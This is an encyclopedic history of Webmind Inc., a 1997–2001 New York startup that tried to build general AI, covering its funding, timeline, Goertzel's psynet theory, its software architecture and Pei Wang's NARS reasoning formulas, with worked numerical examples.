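# Webmind: a dot-com company's attempt to build a thinking machine, 1997 to 2001

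## The company and what it set out to build

Webmind Inc. was a New York software company that tried, between 1997 and 2001, to write a computer program with general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and cognitive scientist, and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, started it as Intelligenesis Corp., a name it kept for most of its life. Its staff peaked at 130, including 60 in Brazil, according to Goertzel's essay *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), dated a week after the company closed. According to his résumé, the company raised roughly $21 million from private investors. It closed on 2 April 2001 with large debts, small revenues and its intelligent program unfinished.

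Staff called that program the Webmind AI Engine, or simply Webmind. Goertzel had used the name for prototypes in 1996, before the company existed, according to a 2001 account by the Real AI Institute, which former staff set up to continue the work. In *11.1281, Jobs*, an advertisement for a linguist, Karin Verspoor (2000) described the aim as the "world's first truly intelligent software program". The company also sold, or tried to sell, simpler products for predicting markets, searching documents and sorting them into categories. These used some of the AI Engine's code or rules taken from it. Their names also included "Webmind", so in writing from those years the word can mean the company, the AI Engine or a product.

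### Timeline

Except where another source appears, the dates below come from Goertzel's essay.

- Late 1996: Pazer, who has left Wall Street to raise her children and write fiction, comes across Goertzel's writing on the web. He is a research fellow in Perth, Australia.
- Early 1997: Goertzel moves back to the United States to work with her. He starts coding in April, and in September his old college friend Ken Silverman takes over most of the programming.
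- Early 1998: Pazer's family provides the first funding. There are now six co-founders. Pei Wang, a researcher on machine reasoning and the first paid employee, joins in April, the month he gives in his *Curriculum Vitae*.
- 22 April 1999: Intelligenesis (1999) announces a new chief executive, the former banker Andy Siciliano, reports more than 50 staff and promises version 1.0 of Webmind by the end of the year.
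- Autumn 1999 to early 2000: engineers, most of them in Brazil, rewrite the core of the AI Engine from scratch.
- Second half of 2000, or the first weeks of 2001: Intelligenesis becomes Webmind Inc.
- Start of 2001: the team completes version 0.5 of the AI Engine, the first in which all the parts run together across many machines.
- 27 January 2001: the company is still hiring. Goertzel (2001), in *mathematician wanted*, asks two mailing lists for candidates.
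- 2 April 2001: the company closes.

The company changed its name from Intelligenesis Corporation to Webmind, Inc., most likely in autumn 2000. Verspoor was recruiting for "Intelligenesis Corporation" on 7 June 2000, but by 19 January 2001 was writing "Webmind, Inc. (formerly Intelligenesis Corporation)" (Verspoor, 2001, *German Computational Linguist at Webmind, Inc*). Goertzel's e-mail addresses narrow the range only a little. Goertzel wrote from a webmind.com address on 26 November 2000 (Goertzel, 2000, *RE: The mathematics of effective perfection*), but used the old intelligenesis.net address a week later (Goertzel, 2000, *RE: Is generalisation a limit to intelligence?*).

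### What "real AI" meant

Goertzel called the goal "real AI". In *Webmind*, an overview of the design, Goertzel (2001) used the term for programs that have general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy, and in which thinking, perception and action work together. Today this is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Goertzel soon used both terms in the title of a book he was planning, *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

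Most AI research at the time had narrower aims. A chess program or a medical diagnosis program could do its one job well but was useless for anything else. Researchers generally assumed that work on separate abilities would add up to general intelligence. Goertzel thought this was only partly true. In his experience, the best way to build an ability on its own was often very different from the best way to build it into a complete mind. For language, for example, the company used databases of grammatical rules handwritten by linguists as a stopgap, and these worked for some purposes. But a general mind, unlike a stand-alone text tool, would also have to revise such rules in light of what it learned.

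Goertzel quoted an estimate by Peter Voss, an entrepreneur and AI theorist, to show how few people shared the goal. Voss reckoned that 80% of people working in AI did not believe in the concept of general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% thought it impossible or very distant; of those remaining, 80% worked on specialized projects for commercial or academic reasons; and of the last group, 80% had the wrong conceptual framework. Taken literally, this leaves 0.16% of the field, or about one researcher in 625. Voss added that nearly all of these lacked the resources to act on their ideas. The repeated 80% is plainly a figure of speech, not a survey result, but it conveys how isolated people with this ambition felt.

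Goertzel reviewed the other projects that had aimed at general intelligence and found fault with each. He thought Cyc, which had been encoding common-sense knowledge in formal logic since 1984, had given up the original aim. Rodney Brooks's Cog project at MIT was working up from animal-like perception and movement towards thought, and Goertzel thought it might succeed, but only after decades. He concluded that nobody else had a serious and comprehensive design for a digital mind. He was looking for funding, however, which gave him a reason to play down his rivals.

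Goertzel's most important comparison was with Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large national programme that he considered the only significant earlier attempt to put all the pieces of a mind together. It failed, and he wrote that other researchers had concluded that building a whole mind at once was a bad idea. He thought the Japanese engineers had lacked a theory of mind to guide them in fitting the pieces together. Much of the argument for the company depended on this explanation, because Goertzel believed he could supply such a theory.

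### Two definitions of intelligence

Goertzel rejected the Turing test, the best-known standard for what counts as an intelligent program, which a program passes if it can imitate a human in a typed conversation. He agreed that intelligence should be judged by behaviour, but thought the test a poor guide to engineering because a program with no human body would have to pretend to know things it could not know, such as the smell of the air in spring.

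His own working definition of intelligence was "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". It concerns only results and leaves open how a system gets them.

Wang defined intelligence by the conditions under which a system works. An intelligent system, roughly, is one that can work and adapt although its knowledge and resources are insufficient. As Goertzel reported the definition, such a system has to be five things at the same time:

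- finite: its computing power and its storage are limited;
- real-time: new tasks can arrive at any moment, and every task has a deadline;
- ampliative: it can go beyond what follows with certainty from its knowledge, and make guesses that later evidence may refute;
- open: it accepts new knowledge whatever the relation to what it already holds, including knowledge that contradicts it;
- self-organized: it adjusts its memory and its methods to what it has met so far, on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

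Goertzel's and Wang's definitions of intelligence lead to different conclusions about an imaginary computer with unlimited memory. The computer stores the best response to every situation the internet could present, so it only has to look up each answer. It would be intelligent by Goertzel's definition, since it would achieve complex goals in a complex environment, but not by Wang's, because it would never be short of knowledge and so would never have to guess, learn or revise its conclusions.

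Nobody could build such a machine, and the two definitions are similar for machines that people can build. Goertzel argued that any physical system able to satisfy his definition would have to be finite, real-time, ampliative and self-organized, which are four of Wang's five conditions. He thought a mathematical proof might be possible, but the company considered the point clear and went on to the design without looking for one.

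Goertzel's definition was useful for describing a finished system, while Wang's constrained the design from the start because it ruled out, for example, a reasoning program that cannot answer until it has all the facts.

Neither definition came with a measurement. Goertzel wrote that the company had no IQ test for Webmind, and that such a test would make little sense until many intelligent programs of the same type existed. What he offered was a list of goals for version 1.0. The program would:

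- converse with people in simple English, to share its conclusions and to gather information;
- learn the preferences of people and of other AI systems, and supply information to suit them;
- communicate with other AI Engines in KNOW, a language made for the purpose;
- write files setting out what it had discovered;
- report on its own state and adjust its own settings;
- predict economic, financial, political and consumer data from numbers and news.

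He conceded that it was subjective whether these goals were complex enough to justify the word "intelligent", so the company had no agreed scale for investors or sceptical colleagues to measure the AI Engine's progress. He expected the first version to be "significantly stupider than humans overall", though better in many particular areas, and thought that a version to rival humans might follow within a couple of years.

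### The internet as a brain and as a market

The complex environment Goertzel had in mind was the internet. He chose it because of the idea of the global brain, which holds that computers and people linked by the network will come to work as one intelligence. Goertzel did not think anyone could build a global brain directly, but he believed that a program able to read the internet, understand much of it and add new knowledge to it could start one forming. He credited the Russian computer scientist Valentin Turchin with publishing such ideas in the early 1970s.

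During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, the internet also attracted large sums from investors, who funded many start-ups that had never made a profit. NYU Stern's *A Letter from the Dean* dates the peak of the boom to 1999 and the crash to April 2000. eWeek's *Operator No. 9* (2001) reported that Webvan, an online grocer, had raised $1.3 billion and was taking bids for its remaining assets by August 2001. Intelligenesis raised its first funding while the boom was growing and closed a year after the crash.

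### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what is known about the company comes from Goertzel. He wrote in his résumé that he considered most of his work from 1998 to 2001 proprietary, and he published only a handful of research papers in those years. The fullest accounts are his two essays of April 2001. The other sources are press reports, a press release, job advertisements, mailing-list posts and a closing notice.

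Goertzel wrote both essays within weeks of the closure, while he was looking for money to continue, which gave him a reason to present the AI Engine as close to completion. He called it three-quarters finished, and in the overview he forecast a first version within 9 to 24 months if funding came. Yet he also wrote that the system was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously, and that he had misjudged how long the work would take. These admissions are the more believable part of his account because they could only hurt his appeal for funds. He also warned that other people who had been present would explain the failure differently.

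The target dates for Webmind slipped repeatedly. In an undated report, evidently from late 1998, the trade journalist John Rogers wrote that the company expected to have Webmind ready for commercial use by the end of January. In April 1999, version 1.0 was promised by the end of that year. At the start of 2001 the software was at version 0.5, and in its closing notice Webmind Inc. gave mid-2002 as the planned completion date. Comparing these dates is a little unfair, since the launch Rogers described was of a tool for financial firms and not of a finished mind, but the forecast of 9 to 24 months still belongs with them.

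Claims about performance need even more caution. Rogers reported the company's own figures from a test of five trading models, run first on numerical data alone and then with Webmind's analysis of text added. The share of winning trades rose from an average of 57% to roughly 84%, and profitability rose by between 300% and more than 1,100%. He did not say what period the test covered, how many trades it included or whether it allowed for trading costs. The models were "optimized", or tuned, and a tuned model usually looks good on the data used to tune it. Rogers also noted that the number of trades fell sharply, and a high success rate can owe more to luck when there are fewer trades. The figures may be accurate, but an outsider cannot judge from them whether the system would have made money.

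Goertzel also said that the company's document classifier was 98% accurate, while other products managed 40 to 60%. A classifier's accuracy depends on which documents it sorts and into how many categories, and he specified neither.

Press coverage is a limited check because reporters relied on the staff to explain the technology. *Artificial IQ* (Sherwood, 2000), a profile in a local New Jersey newspaper, took up Verspoor's comparison between building Webmind and raising a child. The advertisements and the press release were meant to attract recruits and customers, so their descriptions of the technology are flattering. But they were written at the time, without hindsight, which makes them good evidence of what the company was promising and when.

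## Turning a theory of mind into a network of software agents

Goertzel's theory of mind, the psynet model ("psy" for mind, "net" for network), guided the company's engineers. He had developed it in four academic books before the company existed, drawing on philosophy, psychology and the study of complex systems, in which many simple parts interact to produce an order that none of them has on its own.

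In this theory, a mind is a form of organization that could exist in a brain or a computer. Goertzel concluded that a designer had to work out which structures all minds share and find a way to produce them on digital hardware, but did not need to copy the brain.

### Peirce's law of mind

The philosopher who influenced Goertzel most was Charles S. Peirce, an American of the late nineteenth century. Peirce believed in a single law of mind, that ideas spread and affect other ideas that stand to them in "a peculiar relation of affectability". As an idea spreads, it loses intensity but becomes more general and merges with others. Goertzel restated this in modern terms, describing the mind as a network of memories, each an active agent that keeps acting on the memories associated with it.

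In an ordinary computer, by contrast, a stored item stays as it is until the processor fetches it, changes it and puts it back. Remembering and thinking would be the same activity in a mind that followed Peirce's law.

Goertzel acknowledged that others had since described the mind as a network of this sort. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had called it a "society" of agents that cooperate to produce intelligence. Computer scientists were also building "agent systems", mostly to study economic exchange or simple kinds of joint problem-solving. Goertzel thought his model differed because he was most interested in the large structures that form when particular types of agent interact. A society of agents could take almost any shape, but he committed himself to one, the "dual network", which made his theory more specific and so easier to refute.

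### What the psynet model claims

According to Goertzel, a mind is a system of actors, his word for agents that can transform, create and destroy one another. Many actors recognize patterns in the world or in other actors, while others act directly on their surroundings. A pattern, in this sense, is a simpler representation of something. "Birds fly" is a pattern in many memories of birds in flight, because it represents them all and is much shorter.

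Actors also pass attention to related actors, which is another instance of Peirce's law. An actor needs attention to act, so thought tends to move between things with related meanings.

Goertzel (1997), in *From Complexity to Creativity*, argued that some groups of actors would keep themselves in existence, so a crowd of actors that kept changing and destroying one another need not produce only chaos. For example, if A and B together produce C, B and C produce A, and A and C produce B, then each actor soon disappears but the other two make it again, and the group outlasts its members. Goertzel held that thoughts, feelings and beliefs are groups of this kind. This would explain how a thought can outlast the event that prompted it. It would also explain why people hold on to beliefs that do them no good, since the parts of an irrational belief system sustain one another. In the language of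 complex systems, such a group is an attractor, a state that a changing system tends to settle into. Small attractors join to form larger ones.

The largest of them in Goertzel's model is the dual network, a single network organized by both hierarchy and association. Hierarchy appears in vision, where the brain builds lines into shapes and shapes into scenes, and in movement, where a general intention to throw a ball turns into plans for each part of the body and then into commands for single muscles. Association appears in memory, where one thing brings to mind another. Goertzel later compared the network to a library card catalogue that keeps reorganizing itself. Each topic has broader topics above it, narrower topics below it and related topics beside it, and a new heading is worth having only if the things under it are also related to one another.

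A finite mind that keeps creating actors will run out of room, so it has to forget some patterns, preferably the weakest. Creating many actors and discarding the least useful is a form of natural selection. Goertzel considered this process the source of new ideas, in balance with the groups that preserve themselves.

Forgetting also explains why minds need to reason. A mind can keep the pattern "birds fly" after losing most of the memories behind it. Goertzel called a pattern "grounded" to the extent that the mind still holds the experiences it summarizes. A mind with complete memories could check whether birds can fall by recalling birds that fell, but one without those memories has to combine "birds fly" with "flying objects can fall". Reasoning therefore substitutes for experience that the mind has forgotten or never had, including the experience behind what other people have told it.

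Goertzel explained short-term memory in a similar way. Most new information soon loses its value, so a mind should look at it quickly and from many angles. But N items can form 2<sup>N</sup> groups, which means 7 items form 128 and 20 form more than a million. A mind can therefore examine only a very small set of items this thoroughly.

The last claim is that a mind's self consists of the actors that try to recognize the whole mind as a pattern. This pattern is poorly grounded because the mind has forgotten most of its own past, so a mind has to be able to reason before it can have much of a self. Goertzel thought a self would form far more easily among similar minds, because a mind can compare itself with them and learn what they think of it. He therefore counted a community of similar programs among the requirements for real AI, along with a rich supply of data and a world to act on.

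### From claims to software

The company built the AI Engine in two layers. The lower one was the Mind OS, also called the Webmind Core. An operating system such as Windows shares out a computer's memory and processor among programs, and the Mind OS did a similar job for actors. It carried their messages and controlled when they ran. On top of it the company put several kinds of actor:

- nodes, each of which stood for a thing, a concept or a procedure;
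- links, which stood for relations between nodes, such as similarity or inheritance (a sparrow inherits the properties of a bird);
- stimuli, which spread attention between nodes and links;
- wanderers, which moved from node to node and built new links.

The programming language, Java, suited the theory. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an undated manuscript by Goertzel and his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, explains that a Java program consists of "objects", each of which bundles some data with the procedures that work on it. A node was an object of this kind, and it also held links that determined which other nodes it could act on.

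In a white paper for business customers, Goertzel called the node a "middle way" between the two main traditions in AI. Neural networks imitate brain cells, and logic-based programs manipulate statements. A node was more like a group of brain cells with a particular function, since a single cell usually has none by itself.

Webmind had about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link, according to Goertzel. He and his father, probably at an earlier date, put the number of node types at "several dozen". Some types stood for goals, feelings, or situations the system might be in. Version 0.5 had millions of nodes and billions of links, or roughly a thousand links per node.

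Most of the psynet claims had a recognizable counterpart in the software:

| Claim about minds | Counterpart in the AI Engine |
|---|---|
| Actors transform, create and destroy one another | Nodes, links and wanderers; processes that merged, split and deleted nodes |
| Actors recognize patterns | Wanderers, reasoning, and a process that searched for structures that occurred often |
| Attention passes between related actors | Stimuli, activation and importance |
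| Groups of actors sustain themselves | No separate part; these groups were supposed to form by themselves |
| Hierarchy and association form a dual network | Inheritance links for hierarchy, similarity links for association |
| A mind has to forget | Deletion of nodes and links with low importance |
| Reasoning replaces lost experience | Rules that derived new links from old ones |
| A mind has a self | A node for the system itself, on which the ordinary reasoning rules also worked |

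The row about self-sustaining groups differs from the others because nobody could program such groups directly. Goertzel proposed looking for them by deleting a node that stood for an abstract category and seeing whether the rest of the network produced something similar in its place. His working hypothesis was that it would.

The software did not follow the theory exactly on forgetting. A mind in the psynet model loses its old experiences and has to reason without them, but the AI Engine could in principle load them again. A large database, the MindDB, held every node and link the system had ever had, and only stored and retrieved them. Active thinking took place in the AttentionalFocus, where all types of nodes and links worked together and used a lot of processor time. A component between the two only spread attention and moved things out of the database when they became important. Deleting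 a node seems to have removed it from active use but left a copy in the database.

### One cycle, with numbers

Goertzel wrote in the white paper that each node should ideally have its own processor. The company's machines had about four processors each, so millions of nodes had to take turns. Each node or link received processor time according to a number called its importance. This depended partly on its activation, a measure of how much attention was reaching it, and partly on how useful it had recently been to process it.

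Goertzel described these calculations without equations, calling the one for activation "a variant on familiar neural network mathematics" and the one for importance "a special formula". The numbers and the first two rules in the following example therefore only illustrate the kind of calculation involved, and the AI Engine's own formulas were certainly more complicated.

Suppose that a small network has five nodes: OPEC, oil price, petrol price, air fares and tulips. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 and works in both directions:

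- OPEC and oil price: 0.8
- oil price and petrol price: 0.6
- oil price and air fares: 0.4
- air fares and tulips: 0.1 (growers send some flowers by air)

A news story about OPEC arrives and gives that node an activation of 1. The others start at 0.

**Activation spreading.** On each pass, a node keeps half of its activation and adds half of what reaches it through its links:

new activation = ½ × old activation + ½ × sum of (link weight × neighbour's old activation)

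After the first pass, OPEC has fallen to 0.5 and oil price has risen to ½ × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. On the second pass, oil price sends ½ × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 to petrol price and ½ × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 to air fares, although neither is linked directly to OPEC. As in Peirce's law, the idea weakens as it spreads through the network.

**Importance updating.** The example gives equal weight to activation and recent usefulness:

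importance = ½ × activation + ½ × recent usefulness

| Node | Activation at start | After one pass | After two passes | Recent usefulness | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Oil price | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Petrol price | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Air fares | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Tulips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

OPEC is still slightly more active than oil price, but oil price is more important because work on it has recently produced useful results. If processor time is divided in proportion to importance, oil price gets 37% of it and tulips less than 1%.

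**Link building.** A wanderer now compares petrol price with air fares. Goertzel measured how far two things share meaning by dividing the patterns they have in common by all the patterns that either of them has. In symbols, where m(A) is the set of patterns associated with A:

shared meaning = [m(A) ∩ m(B)] ÷ [m(A) ∪ m(B)]

If a node's neighbours are treated as its patterns, petrol price has one pattern (oil price) and air fares has two (oil price and tulips). They share one of the two, so the wanderer builds a similarity link between them with a weight of 0.5. When a later story gives air fares an activation of 1, petrol price will receive 0.25 on the first pass. Without the new link, it would have received nothing until the second pass.

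**Deletion.** Suppose that the system deletes any node whose importance is below 0.05. Tulips goes, along with its link to air fares.

The result depends on the order of the steps. If deletion had come before link building, petrol price and air fares would each have had oil price as their only neighbour, and the similarity link would have had a weight of 1 instead of 0.5. Whoever tunes this tiny system must also choose how much activation a node keeps, how much usefulness counts and the limit for deletion, and each choice changes the effect of the others. The real AI Engine had hundreds of such settings, and Goertzel named them and the engine's slowness as its two main problems at the start of 2001.

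The different types of link made this harder. Some weights came from logical evidence and others from how often two things occurred together, so a weight of 0.6 on one link was not necessarily equivalent to 0.6 on another. The designers had to balance the types so that none dominated the flow of attention.

Other processes added new nodes to the network. One picked out important nodes and merged or divided them. In the example, it might combine petrol price and air fares into a node for the cost of travel. Goertzel loosely compared these processes to biological reproduction, with the rest of the system testing which new ideas were worth keeping.

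### Would the right actors add up to a mind?

The case for the AI Engine was that general intelligence comes from a certain kind of organization, the psynet, and that actors of the right types will settle into that organization if they interact. A computer can run such actors, so by this reasoning a computer can become intelligent.

Goertzel had good reason to start from the organization of the whole mind, which nobody could discover by enlarging a small program. Early AI researchers had expected methods that worked in one small domain, such as moving toy blocks, to work in the wider world, but those methods failed there. Goertzel argued that neural networks and simulated evolution had the same weakness, since a person still had to prepare each problem carefully before the program could solve it. He proposed to "scale down" from the overall structure of a mind instead.

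In 1997 Goertzel called the psynet "necessary and sufficient for mind", but his argument supported a much weaker claim. He sketched a proof that the dual network is an attractor. It starts with stable groups of actors arranged in an associative network. A second network then supervises the first by recognizing patterns among its members. The combination is also stable, so the same argument allows further layers. As he noted, this shows only that the dual network is one state a system of actors might reach, not that it is the only one. Even a complete proof would have established only that the network is stable, which does not make it intelligent.

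He also suggested a test, though a poor one, because it could only confirm his theory. Researchers in Japan planned to grow an artificial brain for a robot kitten by 2002. Goertzel predicted that the kitten would be reasonably intelligent if, and only if, many of the brain's modules recognized patterns and the modules formed a dual network. He said that proof the kitten needed this structure would be strong evidence for his theory, but that a kitten without it would not disprove the theory, because a kitten is so much simpler than a human.

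The psynet model did not settle how much structure a programmer should build in and how much should emerge by itself, and in 1997 Goertzel could see no way to decide in advance. In 1994 he had written a first psynet program in the language Haskell, and according to Goertzel it did little except use up the computer's memory. The company's first version did better, but in 1999 the team shifted its effort from the general framework for interaction to the specialized agents. Goertzel defended the change by comparing it to the brain, which is born with special wiring for language, vision and other abilities. The comparison is fair, but if intelligence depends on having the right specialized parts, the designer needs to know what they are, and the psynet model did not list them.

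Goertzel admitted in April 2001 that the model did not specify how to build a thinking machine. He wrote that "it just told you how not to do it" and gave a general direction. This weakens his claim to have what the Fifth Generation project lacked, because his theory left open most of the decisions about the parts. Those came from Wang's logic, computational linguistics, simulated evolution and a good deal of trial and error.

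By late 2000 Goertzel was nevertheless confident that the design was complete. The team could go through a textbook of psychology or cognitive science and explain how the AI Engine dealt with every aspect of the mind it covered. This was a sensible check for gaps, but it could not show that the parts would work together, or that general intelligence would emerge when they did, which was the central claim. There was very little evidence for that claim. Goertzel wrote that the system was too inefficient for the team to test all of its processes "in realistic situations, or in interesting combinations". The most encouraging result he reported was modest. Settings that worked best for a module by itself were generally at least acceptable when the module ran with the others. The company closed before anyone could find out whether the central claim was true.

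### Was the system too symbolic?

Specialists in areas such as grammar or reasoning about time also objected to the choice of parts, telling Goertzel that his general learning methods would never match their own techniques. He answered that more specialization would make the system brittle, and that it should learn from experience what "time" and "cause" mean.

Other critics thought the AI Engine was "too symbolic". In a symbolic system, one item stands for one concept, such as a node for "bird". In a neural network, a concept is usually spread over many units that have no meaning individually, and the network forms the concept by learning. People who preferred neural networks, or the simple self-modifying systems of Goertzel's own earlier books, doubted that a mind could grow out of parts whose meanings programmers had chosen. The staff knew of this danger, and in Sherwood's profile Verspoor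 described trying to give the program the tools for thought without telling it what to think.

Goertzel had some sympathy with the objection but replied that a less symbolic system could do nothing that his could not. The AI Engine's schemas, the small programs it used to act, could contain networks of the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". These could feed into one another, strengthen connections between things that were active together, and evolve. He argued that such a network differed from an evolving neural network only in its basic units, which were logical operations instead of threshold units, which switch on when their total input reaches a certain level. He called this difference insubstantial. He also saw an advantage in his approach, because the reasoning part of the system could translate such a network into its own terms and reason about it.

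Goertzel was right about what the two kinds of unit can compute. A threshold unit that adds up two inputs of 0 or 1 works as "and" if its threshold is 2, and as "or" if its threshold is 1. But the critics' doubts were about learning, and two systems that can represent the same things may differ enormously in how long they take to learn them. His reply relied on the system learning its own schemas, the part of the design he said needed an inordinate amount of computing power.

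## Making the network reason, learn and be taught

Wang joined the company with his own reasoning program, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). His 1995 doctoral dissertation described version 3.0, and he kept developing the program while he worked on Webmind. In July 1998, *Demo available* (Wang, 1998) announced a version that anyone could run from a web page. Two years later, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (Version 4.1)* (Wang, 2000) presented a demonstration that let users make up their own examples and look at the program's internal workings. Outsiders could therefore try his rules, at least on small problems. Goertzel called NARS his second favourite AI system, and the company built many of the program's ideas into the AI Engine.

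An axiom is a statement that a logical system always treats as true. NARS has no axioms about the world. Its statements about birds or oil prices all come from experience, and new experience can change them. This follows from Wang's definition of intelligence, in which a system has to work with too little knowledge and time.

The basic statement in NARS has the form "S is a kind of P". "Birds fly", for example, becomes "birds are a kind of flying thing". Inheritance links in the AI Engine recorded the same relation, so rules like Wang's could derive a new link in the company's network from two existing ones.

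### Frequency and confidence

Each statement in NARS has a truth value made up of two numbers. *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Wang, 2001) defines both by counting evidence. Wang later revised some of his formulas, so those below all come from this paper, published the year the company closed. The AI Engine's formulas derived from Wang's but may have differed in detail.

Let w be the amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ the part of it that supports the statement. Then:

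frequency: f = w⁺ ÷ w

confidence: c = w ÷ (w + k)

The constant k is normally 1. A system that has seen 100 crows, 95 of them black, gives "crows are black" a frequency of 0.95 and a confidence of 100 ÷ 101, or about 0.99.

If one system has seen a single crow, which was black, and another has seen 10,000 crows, all black, both assign a frequency of 1 to the statement that crows are black. They differ in confidence, which is 0.5 for the first system and 0.9999 for the second. Confidence is the share of the total evidence that the present evidence will make up after one more observation. The second crow doubles a system's evidence, while the thousandth increases it by only about 0.1%.

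High confidence therefore means that new evidence will not easily change the frequency, which may still be far from the truth. For example, a system with data on 999 crows from one unusual flock will give very high confidence to a frequency that may be quite wrong for crows in general.

The counts serve as a scale, and the system does not have to count real crows. A confidence of 0.9 means the system holds the statement as firmly as if it had found nine clear pieces of evidence. Evidence can come from properties as well as examples. If flying things have a certain property and birds have it too, that counts in favour of "birds are a kind of flying thing".

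### Working out that birds can fall

Goertzel's example of reasoning was "birds fly, flying objects can fall, so birds can fall". The following numbers are invented.

- **Flying things can fall.** The system knows of four flying objects, and three of them fell. So f₁ = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and c₁ = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.
- **Birds fly.** The system knows of ten birds, and nine of them fly. So f₂ = 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 and c₂ = 10 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.91.

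Wang's deduction rule gives the truth value of the conclusion:

f = f₁f₂ ÷ (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) = 0.675 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 0.69

c = c₁c₂ × (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) ≈ 0.8 × 0.91 × 0.975 ≈ 0.71

The system concludes that birds can fall, with a frequency of 0.69 and a confidence of 0.71. That confidence corresponds to 0.71 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.4, pieces of evidence. The two premises had 14 pieces between them, so the conclusion is much less firmly supported than either premise.

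Wang derived this rule from extreme cases, in which every number is 0 or 1. If both premises are certainly true, so is the conclusion. If one is certainly true and the other certainly false, the conclusion is false. If both are false, or if the system knows nothing about one of them, no conclusion follows and the confidence is 0. He wrote these requirements using "and" and "or", then extended them to the numbers in between by replacing "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with x + y − xy, the source of the expression f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂.

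If the system now reads about four birds, all of which fell, this report alone would give "birds can fall" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. The revision rule adds up the evidence from both sources. The total is about 6.4 pieces, 5.7 of them positive, which raises the earlier frequency to 0.88 and the confidence to 0.87. Revision is the only one of Wang's main rules that can produce a conclusion more confident than its premises.

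The rule is valid only if the two sources share no evidence. Otherwise the system could count the same observation repeatedly and become certain without new evidence. A system with limited memory can't keep a full record of where every belief came from, so it can't subtract the overlap exactly. When NARS detects an overlap, it keeps the statement with the higher confidence and discards the other.

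Two more rules let the system guess. Induction generalizes from an example, and abduction infers that two things belong together because they share a property. The table shows the results when every premise has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Flying things can fall; birds fly | Birds can fall | 0.81 |
| Induction | Robins sing; robins are birds | Birds sing | 0.45 |
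| Abduction | Birds fly; bats fly | Bats are birds | 0.45 |

The conclusion about bats is false, although its frequency is 1. It does little harm because its confidence is low, and a few facts about fur and feathers would outweigh it. With k at 1, no single induction or abduction can give a confidence above 0.5. Chained deductions also lose confidence. A conclusion reached by deduction alone from seven premises like those in the table has a confidence of 0.48.

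To choose between statements, NARS combines the two numbers into an expectation, which is the odds at which it would bet on the statement:

expectation = c × (f − ½) + ½

The result depends on k. Suppose one method has worked 3 times out of 3 and another 9 times out of 10. With k at 1, the expectations are 0.88 and 0.86, so the system chooses the first method. With k at 10, they are 0.62 and 0.70, so it chooses the second. Wang called k a "personality parameter" and thought it had no best value. Goertzel listed parameters like this, which set how speculative the AI Engine's inferences were, among the hundreds that made the engine so hard to tune.

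Researchers who wanted programs to reason with uncertain knowledge usually used probability theory. Wang objected that a single probability does not record how much evidence supports it, so a program cannot use it to work out how much new evidence should change a belief. The standard approach also requires all of a program's probabilities to be consistent with one another. In NARS, each belief has its own body of evidence, and beliefs may contradict one another. This makes it easier to add knowledge from many sources, but consistency is no longer guaranteed.

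His formulas also involve choices that do not follow from logic alone. Infinitely many functions would meet his conditions for confidence, and he picked a simple one with a natural meaning. He conceded that his approach was not the best in every environment. By 2001 the company had an alternative set of formulas derived from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability based on evidence, but it had not yet determined by experiment when each set worked better.

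### KNOW, a language for facts

People needed a way to put facts into the network, and for this the company designed KNOW, a formal language whose sentences matched the AI Engine's nodes and links. Goertzel illustrated it with "John gives the book to Mary", which became three lines:

- `[give John Mary book1 (1.0 0.9)]` is a "give" link between three nodes: the giver, the receiver and a particular book.
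- `[Inheritance book1 book (1.0 0.9)]` records that this object is a kind of book, so whatever the network knows about books applies to it.
- `[author book1 John (1.0 0.9)]` records that John wrote it.

The third line is odd because the English sentence does not identify John as the author. Goertzel either added a fact for illustration or made a mistake.

He did not explain the two numbers, but they are almost certainly frequency and confidence, in that order. On that reading, all the evidence supports each statement, and the system holds it as firmly as if it had nine pieces of evidence. The 0.9 was probably a standard value for facts that a person typed in, since nobody would have counted nine occasions on which John gave Mary the book. Because it was less than 1, enough contrary evidence could still lower the frequency, which could not happen to an axiom.

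The company planned to convert existing databases into KNOW, and to have people write common-sense facts and useful actions in it. Cyc also relied on common sense typed in by hand. Verspoor, a member of Goertzel's staff, said in Sherwood's profile that it is hard to work out which relationships matter and that encoding them takes a lot of work. She thought such a project reaches a dead end unless the program can also learn for itself. The company therefore treated KNOW as a supplement. Goertzel wrote that encoded knowledge could speed up learning from experience but could never be a mind's main source of information.

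### Finding useful inferences and new concepts

Wang's rules determine which conclusions a system may draw, but not which are worth the processor time. A network of a million nodes has about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of them are not related in any interesting way.

The AI Engine therefore began with a rougher process that needed less computation. Methods resembling neural networks found the nodes loosely associated with each important node, which the company called its "halo". The reasoning process then picked important nodes that it had not worked on recently and looked for logical relations, using the associations as a guide. If petrol prices and air fares often came up in the same news stories, for example, the system would test whether the two were logically related, but it would not compare petrol prices with tulips. It would probably miss a real connection between two things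 that it had not yet associated.

The AI Engine also used reasoning to test new concepts. Besides merging and splitting nodes, it could make a new node by joining several links with a logical formula. In the worked example, one bird in ten does not fly. The system might join "is a bird" and "does not fly" into a node for flightless birds, then look for what they have in common. If it could draw no useful conclusions about them, the node would lose importance and the system would eventually delete it.

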